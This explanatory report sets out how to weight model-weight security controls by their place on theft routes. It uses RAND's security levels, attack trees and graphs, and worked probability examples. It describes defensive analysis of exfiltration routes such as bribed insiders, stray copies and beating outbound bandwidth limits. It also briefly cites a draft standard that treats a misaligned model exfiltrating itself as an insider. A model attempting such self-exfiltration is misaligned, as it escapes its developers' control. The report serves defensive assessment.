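# Weighting model-weight security controls by their position on theft routes

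## Model-weight security levels and the problem of unequal gaps

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training and that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, has published lists of the security controls that an AI developer would need to protect its weights from increasingly capable attackers. An assessor who compares a developer with such a list may find some controls missing and others only partly in place, and then has to decide how much each gap matters.

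One way to decide how much a control should count is to identify the routes by which someone could steal the model weights, where a route is a complete sequence of steps that ends in theft. A control counts for more when its absence opens more routes, or opens one completely. A control weight is the number that expresses how much a control counts in an overall score, and it is unrelated to the model weights that the control protects.

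Someone who steals a leading model's weights avoids the cost of training it, as well as the work of gathering data and improving algorithms. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The thief still has to pay to run the model, which cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words) at 2024 prices, and needs to know its architecture, which they might infer from the weights.

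Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the second *International AI Safety Report* that thieves could also strip the safeguards from the most capable models, and would not face the reputational, legal and commercial pressures that give developers a reason to be careful. Nobody can recall a copy once it has spread. As of December 2025, they knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and cited press reports about models from Meta and Mistral. A leak can begin with someone who received the model legitimately, so it is not necessarily a theft.

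The size of a frontier model's weights gives defenders a natural advantage. The weights fill terabytes, so exfiltrating them, meaning removing a usable copy from the developer's control, involves a transfer large enough to notice or slow down.

### Attackers, attack vectors and levels

Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) drew on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies for *Securing AI Model Weights*, the full report behind RAND's lists. They first defined five categories of attackers' operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, based on the size and skill of a single operation. Each category includes the abilities of those below it. Five security levels, SL1 to SL5, correspond one for one to these categories. The levels are also cumulative, so a developer at SL3 has everything in SL1 and SL2.

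| Attackers | Rough size of one operation | Level | Some measures that first appear at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| OC2, professional opportunists | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 | Model weights only on servers, monitoring of copies |
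| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources but real access | SL3 | Centralised storage, interfaces that resist copying, an insider threat programme |
| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people, one year, up to $10 million, with state resources | SL4 | Hardware limits on output rate, specialised hardware for external interfaces |
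| OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | SL5 | Storage on a completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone |

The definitions are more cautious at higher levels. An SL1 system "can likely thwart" amateurs, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" top-priority state operations, and in 2024 RAND considered SL5 out of reach. OC3 is also an awkward category because it includes both criminal gangs and disgruntled researchers, who would reach the model weights by different routes. RAND grouped them because robust defence against either costs about the same. SL3 contains the measures needed against both, so some of its measures do little against outsiders and others do little against insiders.

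Attack vectors connect the attackers with the measures. RAND lists 38 of them in nine categories:

- running unauthorised code
- compromising existing credentials
- undermining the access control system itself
- bypassing the primary security system altogether
- AI-specific attacks
- nontrivial access to data or networks, for instance through wiretaps or leaked electromagnetic signals
- unauthorised physical access
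- supply chain attacks
- human intelligence, which covers bribery, extortion and the placement of job candidates

A vector is usually only one step in a theft. When RAND's experts judged whether an attack would succeed, they counted direct progress towards the model weights as success, even if further steps remained.

### From feasibility scores to lists of measures

The experts estimated how likely a single operation would be to succeed for each attack vector and attacker category. Nevo and colleagues condensed these estimates into scores from 1 (up to a 20% chance of success) to 5 (more than 80%), in steps of 20 percentage points. The scores roughly reflect where expert opinion centred and are not calculated averages. Each one describes the actor in its category who is best at that attack. Four of the 38 rows show how widely the scores vary. Model extraction, in the last row, means reconstructing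 a model from its answers to queries.

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 | Level at which a countermeasure enters, by the scores alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | SL1 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | SL3 |
| Additional, less secure copies | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | SL1 |
| Model extraction | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | SL4 |

The last column follows from RAND's assignment rule, which places a measure against a given vector at the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 on that vector. The score for bribery first exceeds 1 at OC3, so measures against it belong in SL3, where the insider threat programme appears.

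RAND then adjusted the lists through repeated consultation with experts, who also considered how measures interact and how many layers of defence a system needs. For example, even amateurs score 2 on the vector of less secure copies, so under the rule alone, countermeasures would start at SL1. In the adjusted lists, however, monitoring of model-weight copies starts at SL2 and centralised storage at SL3.

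This procedure sets a threshold for each measure but does not produce control weights. Fourteen vectors first score above 1 at OC3. Ten of them score 2, two score 3, and bribery and extortion each score 4. The rule requires measures against all fourteen equally at SL3, although their estimated chances of success range from 20% to 80%.

An assessor also could not simply use the feasibility scores as control weights. The scores rate attack vectors, and a measure may work against several vectors or be one of several that a single vector calls for. The experts also assumed a victim with roughly SL1 security, plus the specific defence under attack if there was one. An assessor usually needs to know how much easier theft becomes when a developer with most of SL3 in place lacks one measure, which a score of 5 for social engineering against an average technology company does not show.

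The threshold also leaves out some risk below it. RAND describes a score of 1 as "likely infeasible", but the band reaches 20%, and RAND notes that repeated attempts raise the overall chance. If each attempt had a 20% chance of success, five independent attempts would have about a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of succeeding at least once. RAND's counts of the vectors below the threshold also differ. Its text gives eight that are infeasible up to OC3 but feasible for states, its summary gives about a dozen, and its table of scores contains nine. The table is the better basis for work that uses these figures.

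RAND meant the lists to inform a security team's decisions, not to determine whether a developer passes or fails. It calls them "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime." A developer may reach the same goal by other means, and the lists are better suited to identifying a developer that consistently falls short of what experts expect. An assessor who turns them into a score has to justify doing so, because RAND did not supply one.

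### Two developers with one gap each

Consider two invented developers, each with every SL3 measure but one.

One of them has no automated anomaly detection, the software that watches for unusual activity around the model weights. Its absence makes theft somewhat easier by three routes: an outsider with a stolen password, a bribed engineer, and malicious code inside a software library. On each route, the attacker still has to get past an interface that resists copying and a rule that a second person must approve sensitive actions.

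The other developer lacks centralised storage. One of its research teams keeps a copy of the model weights on a server outside the protected store. The developer built its other defences around that store, so none of them would stop an attacker who found the server.

RAND's overview of SL3 contains 40 measures in addition to those carried over from SL1 and SL2, so a simple count gives both developers 39 out of 40. Few security engineers would regard them as equally safe, but it is harder to say which is worse off. An attacker who reaches the stray copy gets everything, but perhaps nobody will reach it. The missing screen helps many attackers a little. If the other barriers on their routes are strong, the stray copy is probably the greater danger. If those barriers are weak and anomaly detection was the main protection, the missing screen may be the greater danger.

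RAND says that attack vectors from different categories can often serve as independent paths to the model weights. In its example, a developer whose security is otherwise comprehensive can still lose the weights through a forgotten copy. RAND adds that extra investment against one category of attack does not make up for a gap in another. Both points count against any score in which strong security in one place offsets an open route elsewhere.

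### Equal counting, expert points and routes

Equal counting is transparent, lets two assessors easily check each other's sums, and suits a cumulative scheme in which a developer missing any measure has not fully reached the level. But it is misleading when the assessor uses the count to describe how far short the developer falls. For example, keeping a risk register (a running list of known risks) is one of the 40 SL3 measures, and it counts as much as centralised storage.

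Experts could account for unequal gaps by assigning points to each control, perhaps ten for centralised storage and one for the risk register. They know things that no diagram contains, such as which policies staff tend to ignore. But points fixed in advance are the same for every developer, whereas the importance of a control depends on what else the developer has. For example, encrypting the stray copy and holding the key elsewhere would make the storage gap much less serious. The points may also depend heavily on who awards them, since RAND's interviewees agreed more readily on which measures belong in a level than on which matter most.

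Path-based weighting derives control weights from the developer's own layout. The assessor draws the theft routes, marks the barriers on each one (a barrier is a control that the attacker must get past to continue) and examines how the routes change when a barrier is missing or weak. The stray copy receives a high control weight because one failure completes a theft. The control weight for anomaly detection depends on how many routes cross it and how strong the remaining barriers are. The same method covers partial gaps, where a control exists but is weaker or narrower than the level requires. For example, if approval by a second person covers the production systems but not the research cluster, only the research routes are easier than they would be under full coverage.

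The idea is older than the concern with model weights. Network defenders have long used attack graphs, which map the states a system can be in and the moves that take an attacker from one state to the next. *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (2026), a thesis on protecting corporate networks, describes AssetRank, a method Sawilla and Ou used in 2008 to compute an importance score for each point in such a graph.

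*Structured but Fragile* (2026), a paper on language models in cybersecurity decisions, gives a small example of how a control's position affects its value. An attacker on an external network wants to reach a database, either directly or through intermediate machines such as a router and a workstation. Four available controls have effectiveness values of 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, where effectiveness means the reduction in an attack's chance of success. The defender can afford two. The best pair is the control rated 0.4 and one of those rated 0.1. It leaves out the strongest control, rated 0.5, because the result depends on which connections each control protects as well as on its strength.

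The effectiveness values in the same example are assumptions, and the paper states that nobody can determine the exact values in practice. Control weights calculated from routes are therefore affected by every such guess and by any mistake in the map. RAND assumes that some attack vectors are still unknown to security experts, and a control that would stop an unknown attack gets no credit for it on a map of known ones. Measures such as the risk register or staff training are also difficult to weight because they improve other controls and don't belong to any particular route. An assessor can reasonably prefer the path-based method to equal counting or expert points while still treating its results as estimates.

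### What assessors and developers have published

No AI developer or assessor appears to have published a weighting of model-security controls based on their positions on theft routes. Some may exist in private, since a map of the routes into a developer's systems would also help an attacker. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for rigorous third-party verification of developers' safety and security claims, accepts that many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential. It also finds that even the best current outside assessments of AI lack features that are normal in more established industries. Its four assurance levels grade how thorough an audit is, from a time-bounded review to continuous verification, but do not indicate how much each control should count.

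Existing publications set priorities on other grounds. RAND names eight urgent recommendations, including centralising all copies of the model weights and reducing the number of people with access. It chose them because they are critical, mostly achievable within about a year and not yet fully in place at leading developers. The list is sensible advice on what to do next, but it mixes importance with feasibility and does not rank the eight recommendations.

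*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft for RAND's highest security level, prioritises requirements that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and specialised hardware. However, it justifies one requirement by reasoning about theft routes. A physical limit on the bandwidth leaving the enclave that holds the model weights should prevent exfiltration even if other security measures fail. The draft does not give this limit a number.

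Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) likewise describes several layers of defence, from identity checks to encrypted processing, and refers readers to RAND for details. It identifies the model weights after final training as the most likely immediate target. This ranks the assets to protect, but not the controls around them.

Other work supplies parts of the method. *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026), a newer RAND resource, recommends controls based on a user's answers. It addresses AI systems in general rather than the theft of model weights specifically. Its control tables pair each control with the threats it mitigates. For example, they list restricting a model's interface to authorised users beside model stealing and several kinds of broken authorisation. An assessor can see from these tables which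 attacks a control bears on, but not how many routes depend on it.

*MATRA* (2026), a method for modelling threats to AI agents, comes closer to describing attack routes. Its users start from a harmful outcome and break it into the attacker's objectives. They then choose techniques that could achieve those objectives, noting the controls already in place, and link each technique to a specific point of entry in the system under review.

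## Drawing the routes an attacker could take to the model weights

Working backwards from a completed theft, as MATRA's users do from a harmful outcome, is safer than starting from a developer's list of defences, because an assessor who starts from that list will mostly find the attacks those defences address. The assessor first decides what counts as theft, which attackers to consider and where the developer's system ends. The assessor then lists every place that holds the model weights and traces each one back to the points where an attacker could begin. Finally, the assessor marks the barriers along each route and lists the smallest combinations of barrier failures that would let a theft succeed.

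### Theft, attacker and boundary

A theft is complete when a usable copy of the model weights is outside the developer's control. An attacker who has copied an encrypted file without its key, or who controls a server holding the weights but cannot move terabytes off it, has not completed the theft. The diagram should show both positions as intermediate points on a route.

Whether to include imitation of the model is a separate decision. RAND set out to cover imitation as well as copying, so its attack vectors include model distillation, which means training a second model on the first one's answers. A distilled model does not contain the original weights, and an attacker can make one through the public interface, bypassing most of the barriers around the weights. Schneier's *Attack Trees* (1999), the article that gave the method its name, draws a separate tree for each of the attacker's goals.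 Under that rule, distillation and sabotage of the model each get their own diagram.

The choice of attacker determines which parts of a diagram matter. Schneier's examples are organised criminals, who can pay for expensive attacks and will risk prison, and bored graduate students, who usually won't resort to bribery or blackmail. RAND's categories do the same job for model weights. Because the categories are cumulative, one diagram can serve several of them, with failure probabilities that rise as the attacker's money, skill and time increase. (A barrier's failure probability is the chance that one attack operation gets past it.)

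The boundary determines what the assessor examines and what they take on trust. If a developer rents computers from a cloud provider and the boundary includes the provider's staff, the diagram needs routes that begin with them. Otherwise, the assessor is assuming that none of the staff will help a thief, and should write that down. Schneier uses attack trees to expose such assumptions. For example, the security of the email encryption program PGP might depend on nobody being able to bribe its programmers.

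### Copies and starting points

Developers keep model weights in more places than the main store. Thiergart and colleagues name four activities that need direct access to them: training, inference (running the model), fine-tuning and mechanistic interpretability (studying a model's internal workings). Any system that does one of these holds the weights at least temporarily. An assessor can use the list to check a developer's inventory of where its weights are held.

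| Place | Why the model weights are there | What an inventory may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Training systems | Training saves intermediate versions | Old versions and backups |
| Research systems | Researchers fine-tune and study the model | Working copies on other servers |
| Internal use | Staff and AI agents run the model | Test installations |
| Public service | Servers answer customers' queries | Copies at other sites or cloud providers |
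| Customer premises | Some customers run the model themselves | Copies left after a contract ends |

For each place, the assessor asks what an attacker must have just before the copy leaves, then how they could have obtained it, and repeats the question for each earlier step. To take the weights from a public server, for example, an attacker needs a process that can read them and a connection that can carry them away. The attacker might get the process through an administrator's account or malicious code in the software that runs the model, and might get the account through a stolen password or a bribed engineer. The assessor stops at something the attacker can have at the outset, such as an internet connection, money, a job offer or a contract to supply software. A route may also start with the model itself. Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned model that tries to exfiltrate itself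 as a kind of insider, although their first draft contains no measures specific to it.

Working backwards also saves effort. Jha, Sheyner and Wing point out in *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs* that a search starting from the attacker's goal never explores weaknesses that cannot help the attacker reach it.

Barriers go on the diagram at the points where they would stop an attacker. A useful test is whether the control would close the route if it worked perfectly. A copy-resistant interface passes on every route that uses it. An access log fails because even a complete record of a theft doesn't prevent it. Monitoring passes only if someone would see the alarm and act before the copy left.

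### Attack trees and minimal attack sets

An attack tree puts the attacker's goal at the top and breaks it into smaller and smaller sub-goals, ending in steps that need no further breakdown, called leaves. The attacker needs only one of the sub-goals under an OR node but all of those under an AND node. In Schneier's example, a thief can open a safe by picking the lock, learning the combination, cutting the safe open or arranging for a faulty installation. One way to learn the combination is to eavesdrop, which is an AND node because the thief must listen to a conversation and the owner must say the combination during it.

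The assessor can assign a value to each leaf of the tree and work up to the root. If the values are "possible" and "impossible", an OR node is possible when at least one of its branches is, and an AND node is possible only when all of its branches are. If the values are costs, an OR node costs as much as its cheapest branch, and an AND node costs the sum of its branches.

Schneier uses the cost of breaking into a safe to show how much a countermeasure achieves. Without special equipment, the cheapest attack is to bribe the person who knows the combination, for $20,000. If the owner pays that person more, the price of a bribe might rise to $80,000, but the thief can instead hire thugs to make threats for $60,000. The countermeasure therefore raises the cost of the cheapest attack by only $40,000. Alternative routes limit what any one control can achieve, which is the main reason to draw the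 routes before weighting controls.

Two people can draw the same attacks as different trees, so it helps to know what a tree means apart from its layout. Mauw and Oostdijk, in *Foundations of Attack Trees*, define its meaning as a set of attacks, where each attack is a collection of leaf steps. The branching above the leaves helps people organise their thoughts but does not affect the meaning. In their example, the goal is a free lunch. One branch requires the diner to order a meal AND leave without paying, either through the bathroom window OR by running. This branch contains two of the tree's six attacks: ordering and climbing out, and ordering and running.

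Two rules turn any attack tree into a list of routes. An AND inside another AND merges into it, and an AND that contains an OR splits into one copy for each alternative. Mauw and Oostdijk prove that two trees describe the same attacks exactly when these rules, used in either direction, can turn one into the other. Assessors can use this to check whether two trees disagree about routes or differ only in layout.

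The assessor uses the list to find the minimal attack sets, which are the smallest sets of barriers whose combined failure lets the theft succeed. To do this, the assessor replaces each step with the barrier it must defeat, then deletes any set that contains the whole of another. For example, if failure of the control on stray copies is enough for the theft to succeed, a set that also includes a stolen password is redundant.

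Some calculations on an attack tree give different results when the same attacks are laid out differently. Mauw and Oostdijk show that calculating from the leaves up avoids this when the rule for AND distributes over the rule for OR, as multiplication distributes over addition. Finding the cheapest attack meets this condition, but finding the cost of defending against every attack does not. The defence calculation takes the cheapest adequate barrier for each attack and adds up the costs, so if three attacks share a barrier and the tree lists them separately, it counts that barrier's cost three times.

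### Attack graphs and shared steps

Trees become awkward when an attacker can move among many machines. Jha and colleagues instead use attack graphs, in which a route is a path from a starting state to one where the attacker has succeeded. Each state records the whole situation at one moment, including which services are running, which machines trust each other and what the attacker controls.

Jha and colleagues give an example with two machines behind a firewall, where the attacker wants full control of the second machine, which runs a database. On one path, the attacker takes over the first machine through a flaw in its remote-login service, then plants a file on the second that makes it accept logins from the first without a password. The attacker then logs in and uses another flaw to gain full control. When the researchers added two machines, four kinds of attack and some further vulnerabilities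 and firewall settings, the graph grew to 5,948 states and 68,364 moves.

This growth occurs because every state records the whole network, and *n* yes-or-no facts can produce up to 2ⁿ states. In *A Scalable Approach to Attack Graph Generation*, Ou, Boyer and McQueen (2006) tried the same kind of tool on ten machines with five vulnerabilities each and got a graph with 10 million edges. Many of its paths differed only in the order of unrelated steps.

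Ou and colleagues instead used a graph in which each node is a single fact, such as "the attacker controls the web server", and edges connect the fact to its possible causes. A fact holds if any one of its causes does (OR), and a cause holds only if all of its conditions do (AND). In their example, an attacker who controls a web server can alter programs on a file server through either a software flaw or careless sharing settings. Both routes depend on the same web-server node, whereas a tree without shared nodes would repeat everything that leads up to it. The graphs grow polynomially with the size of the network, and they built them for fully connected networks of 1,000 machines on an ordinary computer of the time.

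*MulVAL* (Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel, 2005), the network analyser on which the 2006 work builds, assumes that an attacker never loses a privilege once they have it, so the order of steps makes no difference. This is reasonable for an intruder whom nobody notices, but it leaves out a security team that finds the intruder and shuts them out. An assessor who wants to count such a team has to add it as a barrier and estimate how often it would act in time.

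A small graph can contain an unmanageable number of routes. Jha and colleagues give an example in which the attacker can take or skip each of *n* steps. The graph's size is proportional to *n*, but it contains 2ⁿ different attack sets, which is more than a million when *n* is 20. Most of these sets are not minimal because they include steps the attacker could skip, but a program that lists every path will still produce them.

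The same paper explains how to find cuts. A cut is a set of barriers that together block every route, so it must include at least one barrier from each attack set. Finding the smallest cut is the "hitting set" problem, which is NP-complete, so exact methods can become impractically slow as the graph grows. Jha and colleagues approximate the smallest cut by repeatedly picking the barrier found in the most attack sets not yet blocked. With a dozen barriers, an assessor can usually find the cuts by hand.

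### Choosing a diagram and filling its gaps

A tree suits an assessment with a few dozen steps, especially when many of them involve people, buildings or suppliers. Readers can follow it without training, and a second assessor can check it branch by branch. Basic trees don't show the order of steps, though later versions have an ordered AND for cases such as entering a data centre before installing hardware there. A graph is better for a large internal network, where attackers can reach the same machine in many ways and may return to machines they have already visited. Jha and colleagues consider hand-drawn graphs impractical beyond about a hundred nodes.

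An assessor can combine a hand-drawn attack tree with a graph tool. The tool analyses the internal network and supplies one leaf of the tree, such as "an outsider reaches the server that holds the weight interface". Schneier notes that someone who uses a safe as part of a larger system similarly needs only the value at the top of the safe's tree, and can leave the details to a specialist. Combining the methods works only if the leaf shares no barriers with the rest of the tree. If the same login system protects both, the assessor has to draw that system separately.

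Software can draw the network part of the routes because scanners collect most of the information. One such program, MulVAL, takes in reports of known flaws, the settings of each machine, the firewall rules, a list of users and their accounts, and a policy on who may see what. It then applies general rules about what an attacker can do with each flaw. For a network of 2,000 similar machines, applying the rules took about 16 seconds once the scans were complete.

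These inputs don't cover whether an employee would take a bribe, how strong a door is or how carefully a supplier checks its code. Leaving these out can change what a result means. Ou and colleagues ran MulVAL on part of a network with 700 users and found four known flaws on its workstations. One let an outside attacker reach users' files, and the administrators fixed it. To exploit the other three, an attacker needed an account on the machine. The analysis treated everyone with an account as trustworthy, so the administrators could leave those flaws alone and avoid a restart. If an attacker could bribe one of those users, the three flaws might become steps on a route.

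Assessors therefore have to add such routes by hand. They can represent a bribed employee as an attacker who starts with that employee's account, and a burglar as one who starts with control of a machine in the building. For compromised supplier code, they can use a MulVAL feature that adds a hypothetical flaw to a program and repeats the analysis. Testing every pair of hypothetical flaws took 273 seconds for a network of 1,000 machines with 20 kinds of software.

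Scans also go out of date. *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening*, a thesis, reports that graphs of real Active Directory systems, which manage accounts and permissions in Microsoft networks, often have hundreds of thousands of nodes and millions of edges. It also reports that these graphs can change whenever an administrator signs in, because the login may leave reusable credentials in the machine's memory. An assessor should put a date on the diagram and consider what a scan at a busier hour would have found.

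### Why RAND's scores do not multiply

RAND's 38 attack vectors are a good checklist for the parts of a route that scanners miss, since they include bribery, break-ins and supply chain attacks. But an assessor has to join them into routes. For example, an attacker may get a password through social engineering and turn it into administrator rights by "expanding illegitimate access", but still has to read the weights and get them out. RAND doesn't score attackers' skill at combining such steps.

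Multiplying RAND's feasibility scores for the steps on a route does not give the probability that an attacker completes it, because of how RAND defines the scores. They are defined for an SL1 victim, so they will usually be too high for a developer with most of SL3 in place. They also count partial progress as success. A stolen password and an exposed login key would each qualify, yet an attacker with both may be no further along than an attacker with one.

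Another part of the definition has the opposite effect, making the product too low. Each estimate already includes the attacker's ability to carry out any earlier attacks that the step requires, and their willingness to go ahead. Suppose an attacker has a 40% chance of getting into a network and, once inside, a 50% chance of gaining administrator rights, so the chance of doing both is 20%. Under RAND's definition, the estimate for the second step would already be 20%, because it includes getting in. Multiplying it by 40% counts getting in twice and gives 8%, less than half the right answer. This error won't necessarily cancel the one from the SL1 victim.

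The scores are also too coarse. A score of 2 covers 20% to 40%, so multiplying three steps with that score could give anything from 0.8% to 6.4%. And because each score reflects the category's best actor for that attack, a route could combine the hacking skills of a criminal gang with the building pass of a disgruntled employee, as if one attacker had both.

For each barrier, a route calculation needs the probability that the chosen attacker, having reached it, gets past it at this developer. RAND's scores can help an assessor decide which steps to include for each attacker category, but the probabilities have to come from evidence about the developer.

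### The SL5 draft as a system to draw

The preliminary SL5 standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, describes a system in enough detail to practise drawing routes. Model development, training and internal use take place on a network with no connection to any outside network. This network may span several sites joined by encrypted links. It contains Weight Enclaves, which are isolated areas for the systems that need direct access to the model weights. Each enclave occupies a single site and runs only code that the developer has tested and cryptographically signed. Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave, and larger transfers must use encrypted physical media. The rooms that house the network are shielded against leaking signals, and at least two authorised people must be present at all times.

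Working back from a copy outside the network, an assessor finds several ways out of an enclave:

- **Through the data connection.** The attacker needs code in the enclave that can read the weights AND a way to beat the outbound limit AND a way to cross from the isolated network to the outside.
- **On physical media.** The attacker needs the media AND the key that decrypts it.
- **From the hardware.** The attacker needs access to a chip or its emissions AND a way past the protections against tampering or leakage.

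The outbound limit applies only to the first of these routes. It may well hold there when other defences fail, as the draft intends, but it does nothing to prevent the theft of a disk. To form a cut, which blocks every route, it must be combined with barriers on the other two.

How well the limit works depends on the size of the model and how long the attacker can keep copying. Suppose the weights fill 2 terabytes and the limit is 1 megabit per second. A thief using the whole connection would need about 185 days, less than the year that an OC4 operation can last. At a tenth of that rate, the copy would take about five years. Thiergart and colleagues leave developers to set the limit according to model size and threat, and note that the approach works only if the outputs that must leave the enclave are much smaller than the weights.

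The draft also describes a route that a list of forbidden actions would not cover. An attacker might combine several operations, each authorised, that together extract the weights. Thiergart and colleagues say that current hardware security lacks a mechanism to prevent this. In an attack tree, this route is an AND node whose leaves are all permitted actions, so the assessor has to consider what those actions can do in combination.

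A diagram based on the draft alone would make the system look weaker than a finished SL5 system should be, because the draft does not yet include most ordinary controls.

### A small model with numbers

A much smaller invented developer is enough to show how the calculations work. It keeps its model weights in a protected store, behind an interface that resists copying and a limit on outbound data. It also has a control meant to prevent stray copies outside the store. The attacker is a single operation that tries every route open to it. In this model:

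**Theft = stray copy taken OR [(stolen credential OR compromised supplier code OR insider) AND weight interface beaten AND outbound data limit beaten]**

| Barrier | What its failure means | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Stray-copy control | The attacker finds and takes a copy outside the store | 0.05 |
| Credential protection | The attacker obtains a working login | 0.3 |
| Supplier vetting | Malicious code arrives through a supplier | 0.2 |
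| Personnel vetting | The attacker has help from an insider | 0.1 |
| Weight interface | The attacker reads the full weights through it | 0.2 |
| Outbound limit | The attacker gets the copy out despite the limit | 0.1 |

Expanding the AND over the three alternatives in the inner bracket gives three attack sets, and the stray copy is a fourth. No set contains another, so all four are minimal. If the barriers fail independently, the probability that all the barriers in a set fail is the product of their failure probabilities.

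| Minimal attack set | Chance that all its barriers fail |
|---|---|
| Stray-copy control | 0.05 |
| Credential protection, weight interface, outbound limit | 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.006 |
| Supplier vetting, weight interface, outbound limit | 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.004 |
| Personnel vetting, weight interface, outbound limit | 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.002 |

The cuts follow from the same list. Every cut must include the stray-copy control, because it is the only barrier in its attack set. To block the other three routes, the developer can rely on the weight interface, on the outbound limit, or on all three entry barriers together. Two of the entry barriers are not enough, since the attacker can use the third way in. The model therefore has three minimal cuts:

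- stray-copy control and weight interface
- stray-copy control and outbound limit
- stray-copy control, credential protection, supplier vetting and personnel vetting

The theft fails if all the barriers in at least one of these cuts hold. The interface and the outbound limit are choke points, places that many routes pass through, and either can replace three entry barriers in a cut. Turning these observations into control weights requires a formula.

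The four probabilities in the table of attack sets add up to 6.2%, but this is slightly too high because it counts some operations more than once. An attacker may, for example, obtain both a login and an insider's help. The exact calculation begins with the chance that at least one entry barrier fails:

1 − (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.496

The attacker must also beat the interface and the outbound limit:

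0.496 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.00992

So the routes into the protected store succeed about 1% of the time. Adding the stray copy gives the total:

1 − (0.95 × 0.99008) = 0.0594

The chance of theft is about 5.9%. Most of it comes from the stray copy, even though its control is the least likely of the six to fail.

The layout matters here because this way of combining probabilities does not meet Mauw and Oostdijk's condition. An assessor who drew the four attack sets as separate branches and treated them as independent would get 6.1%. That figure is wrong because the three longer branches share the interface and the outbound limit, so they tend to succeed or fail together. The calculation is correct when each barrier appears once, as in the formula for the model. The error is small here, but it is larger when the shared barriers are weaker.

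Treating the barriers themselves as independent is a stronger assumption. One administrator account might control both the interface and the outbound limit, so an attacker who took it over would defeat both. In the worst case, the interface fails every time the outbound limit does. The chance of beating both then rises from 2% to 10%, and the chance of theft rises to about 9.7%, even though the six failure probabilities stay the same.

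## Matching controls to attack steps with public threat catalogues

Each of the six barriers in the invented model could stand for several controls at a real developer. Credential protection, for example, might combine multifactor authentication, a limit on failed logins and staff training against fraudulent emails. The assessor has to work out which controls act on which step, and a second assessor must be able to follow the reasoning. Public catalogues of attack techniques help with both, because they give attack steps standard names and other people have already matched many of the techniques to controls. Some organisations also turn these matches into scores, which look like ready-made control weights.

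### ATT&CK and ATLAS

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, created ATT&CK in 2013 to catalogue the methods attackers use in real intrusions. ATT&CK groups these methods by tactic, meaning the attacker's goal at a given stage, such as gaining initial access or exfiltrating data. Each tactic contains techniques for reaching that goal, and many techniques have sub-techniques. One technique can serve several tactics. For example, logging in with a legitimate user's account ("Valid Accounts") can give an attacker both access to a network and more privileges within it. ATT&CK also records which groups and malicious programs have used each technique, and lists mitigations.

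According to the October edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the main catalogue in version 20, which covers ordinary organisations' systems, has 15 tactics, 227 techniques, 479 sub-techniques and 44 mitigations. People usually view this catalogue as a matrix with one column per tactic. The columns run roughly in the order of an attack, but the matrix does not show which techniques enable others, so it is not an attack graph.

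ATLAS is MITRE's equivalent of ATT&CK for AI systems. It includes demonstrations by researchers as well as real attacks, and shares some techniques with ATT&CK, such as phishing. Several of its entries match steps in the theft of model weights. "Full ML Model Access" describes an attacker with access to the whole model, "Exfiltration via Cyber Means" is theft by ordinary hacking, and "Exfiltration via ML Inference API" is extraction through the model's query interface.

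*MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that one project with industry helped add or update more than 45 ATLAS techniques and sub-techniques, and that MITRE now publishes new versions monthly. A new filter separates emerging threats from mature ones. This helps assessors estimate failure probabilities, because a laboratory demonstration should not get the same probability as a method that criminals use every week.

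### How a coverage mapping works

A coverage mapping is a table of the attack techniques that each control prevents, detects or helps respond to. The best-known public example links ATT&CK to SP 800-53, a catalogue of security and privacy controls from NIST, the US standards agency. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a company-funded research group within MITRE, produced it by reading ATT&CK's advice on mitigating each technique and judging which NIST controls would put that advice into practice. For example, it pairs ATT&CK's technique for guessing passwords by repeated attempts with AC-7, a NIST control that limits consecutive failed logins. The mapping contains more than 6,300 such pairs, according to its project page, *NIST 800-53 Controls to ATT&CK Mappings*.

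Each row contains little beyond a control and the technique it maps to. Rahman and Williams (2022), in *An investigation of security controls and MITRE ATT&CK techniques*, point out that a row does not show whether the control stops the technique fully or partly, or whether it works only in combination with others. Assessors need this information to draw a route. Suppose three controls map to one step, and each has a failure probability of 0.2. If any one of them can stop the attacker alone, the attacker must beat all three, and the chance of that is 0.2³ = 0.008. If the defence works only when all three hold, the attacker needs to beat just one, and the chance is 1 − 0.8³ = 0.488. The mapping has the same three rows in both cases, but the attacker is about 60 times more likely to succeed in the second.

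The mapping also leaves out whole families of controls, because the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 Mapping Scope* limits it to technical and operational measures that mitigate a technique. Policies, management controls and controls that only monitor are out of scope. These limits are reasonable for a table about defending computer networks, but they matter a great deal for model weights.

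| Out of scope | The Center's reason | What an assessor of model-weight security loses |
|---|---|---|
| Personnel security | It concerns procedures for managing individuals | Vetting against bribed or planted staff |
| Physical and environmental protection | It concerns physical space | Locks, guards and shielded rooms |
| Awareness and training | It is general and does not target specific threats | Training against social engineering |
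| Audit and incident response | They detect incidents but do not mitigate them | Logs, and teams that could stop a copy in progress |
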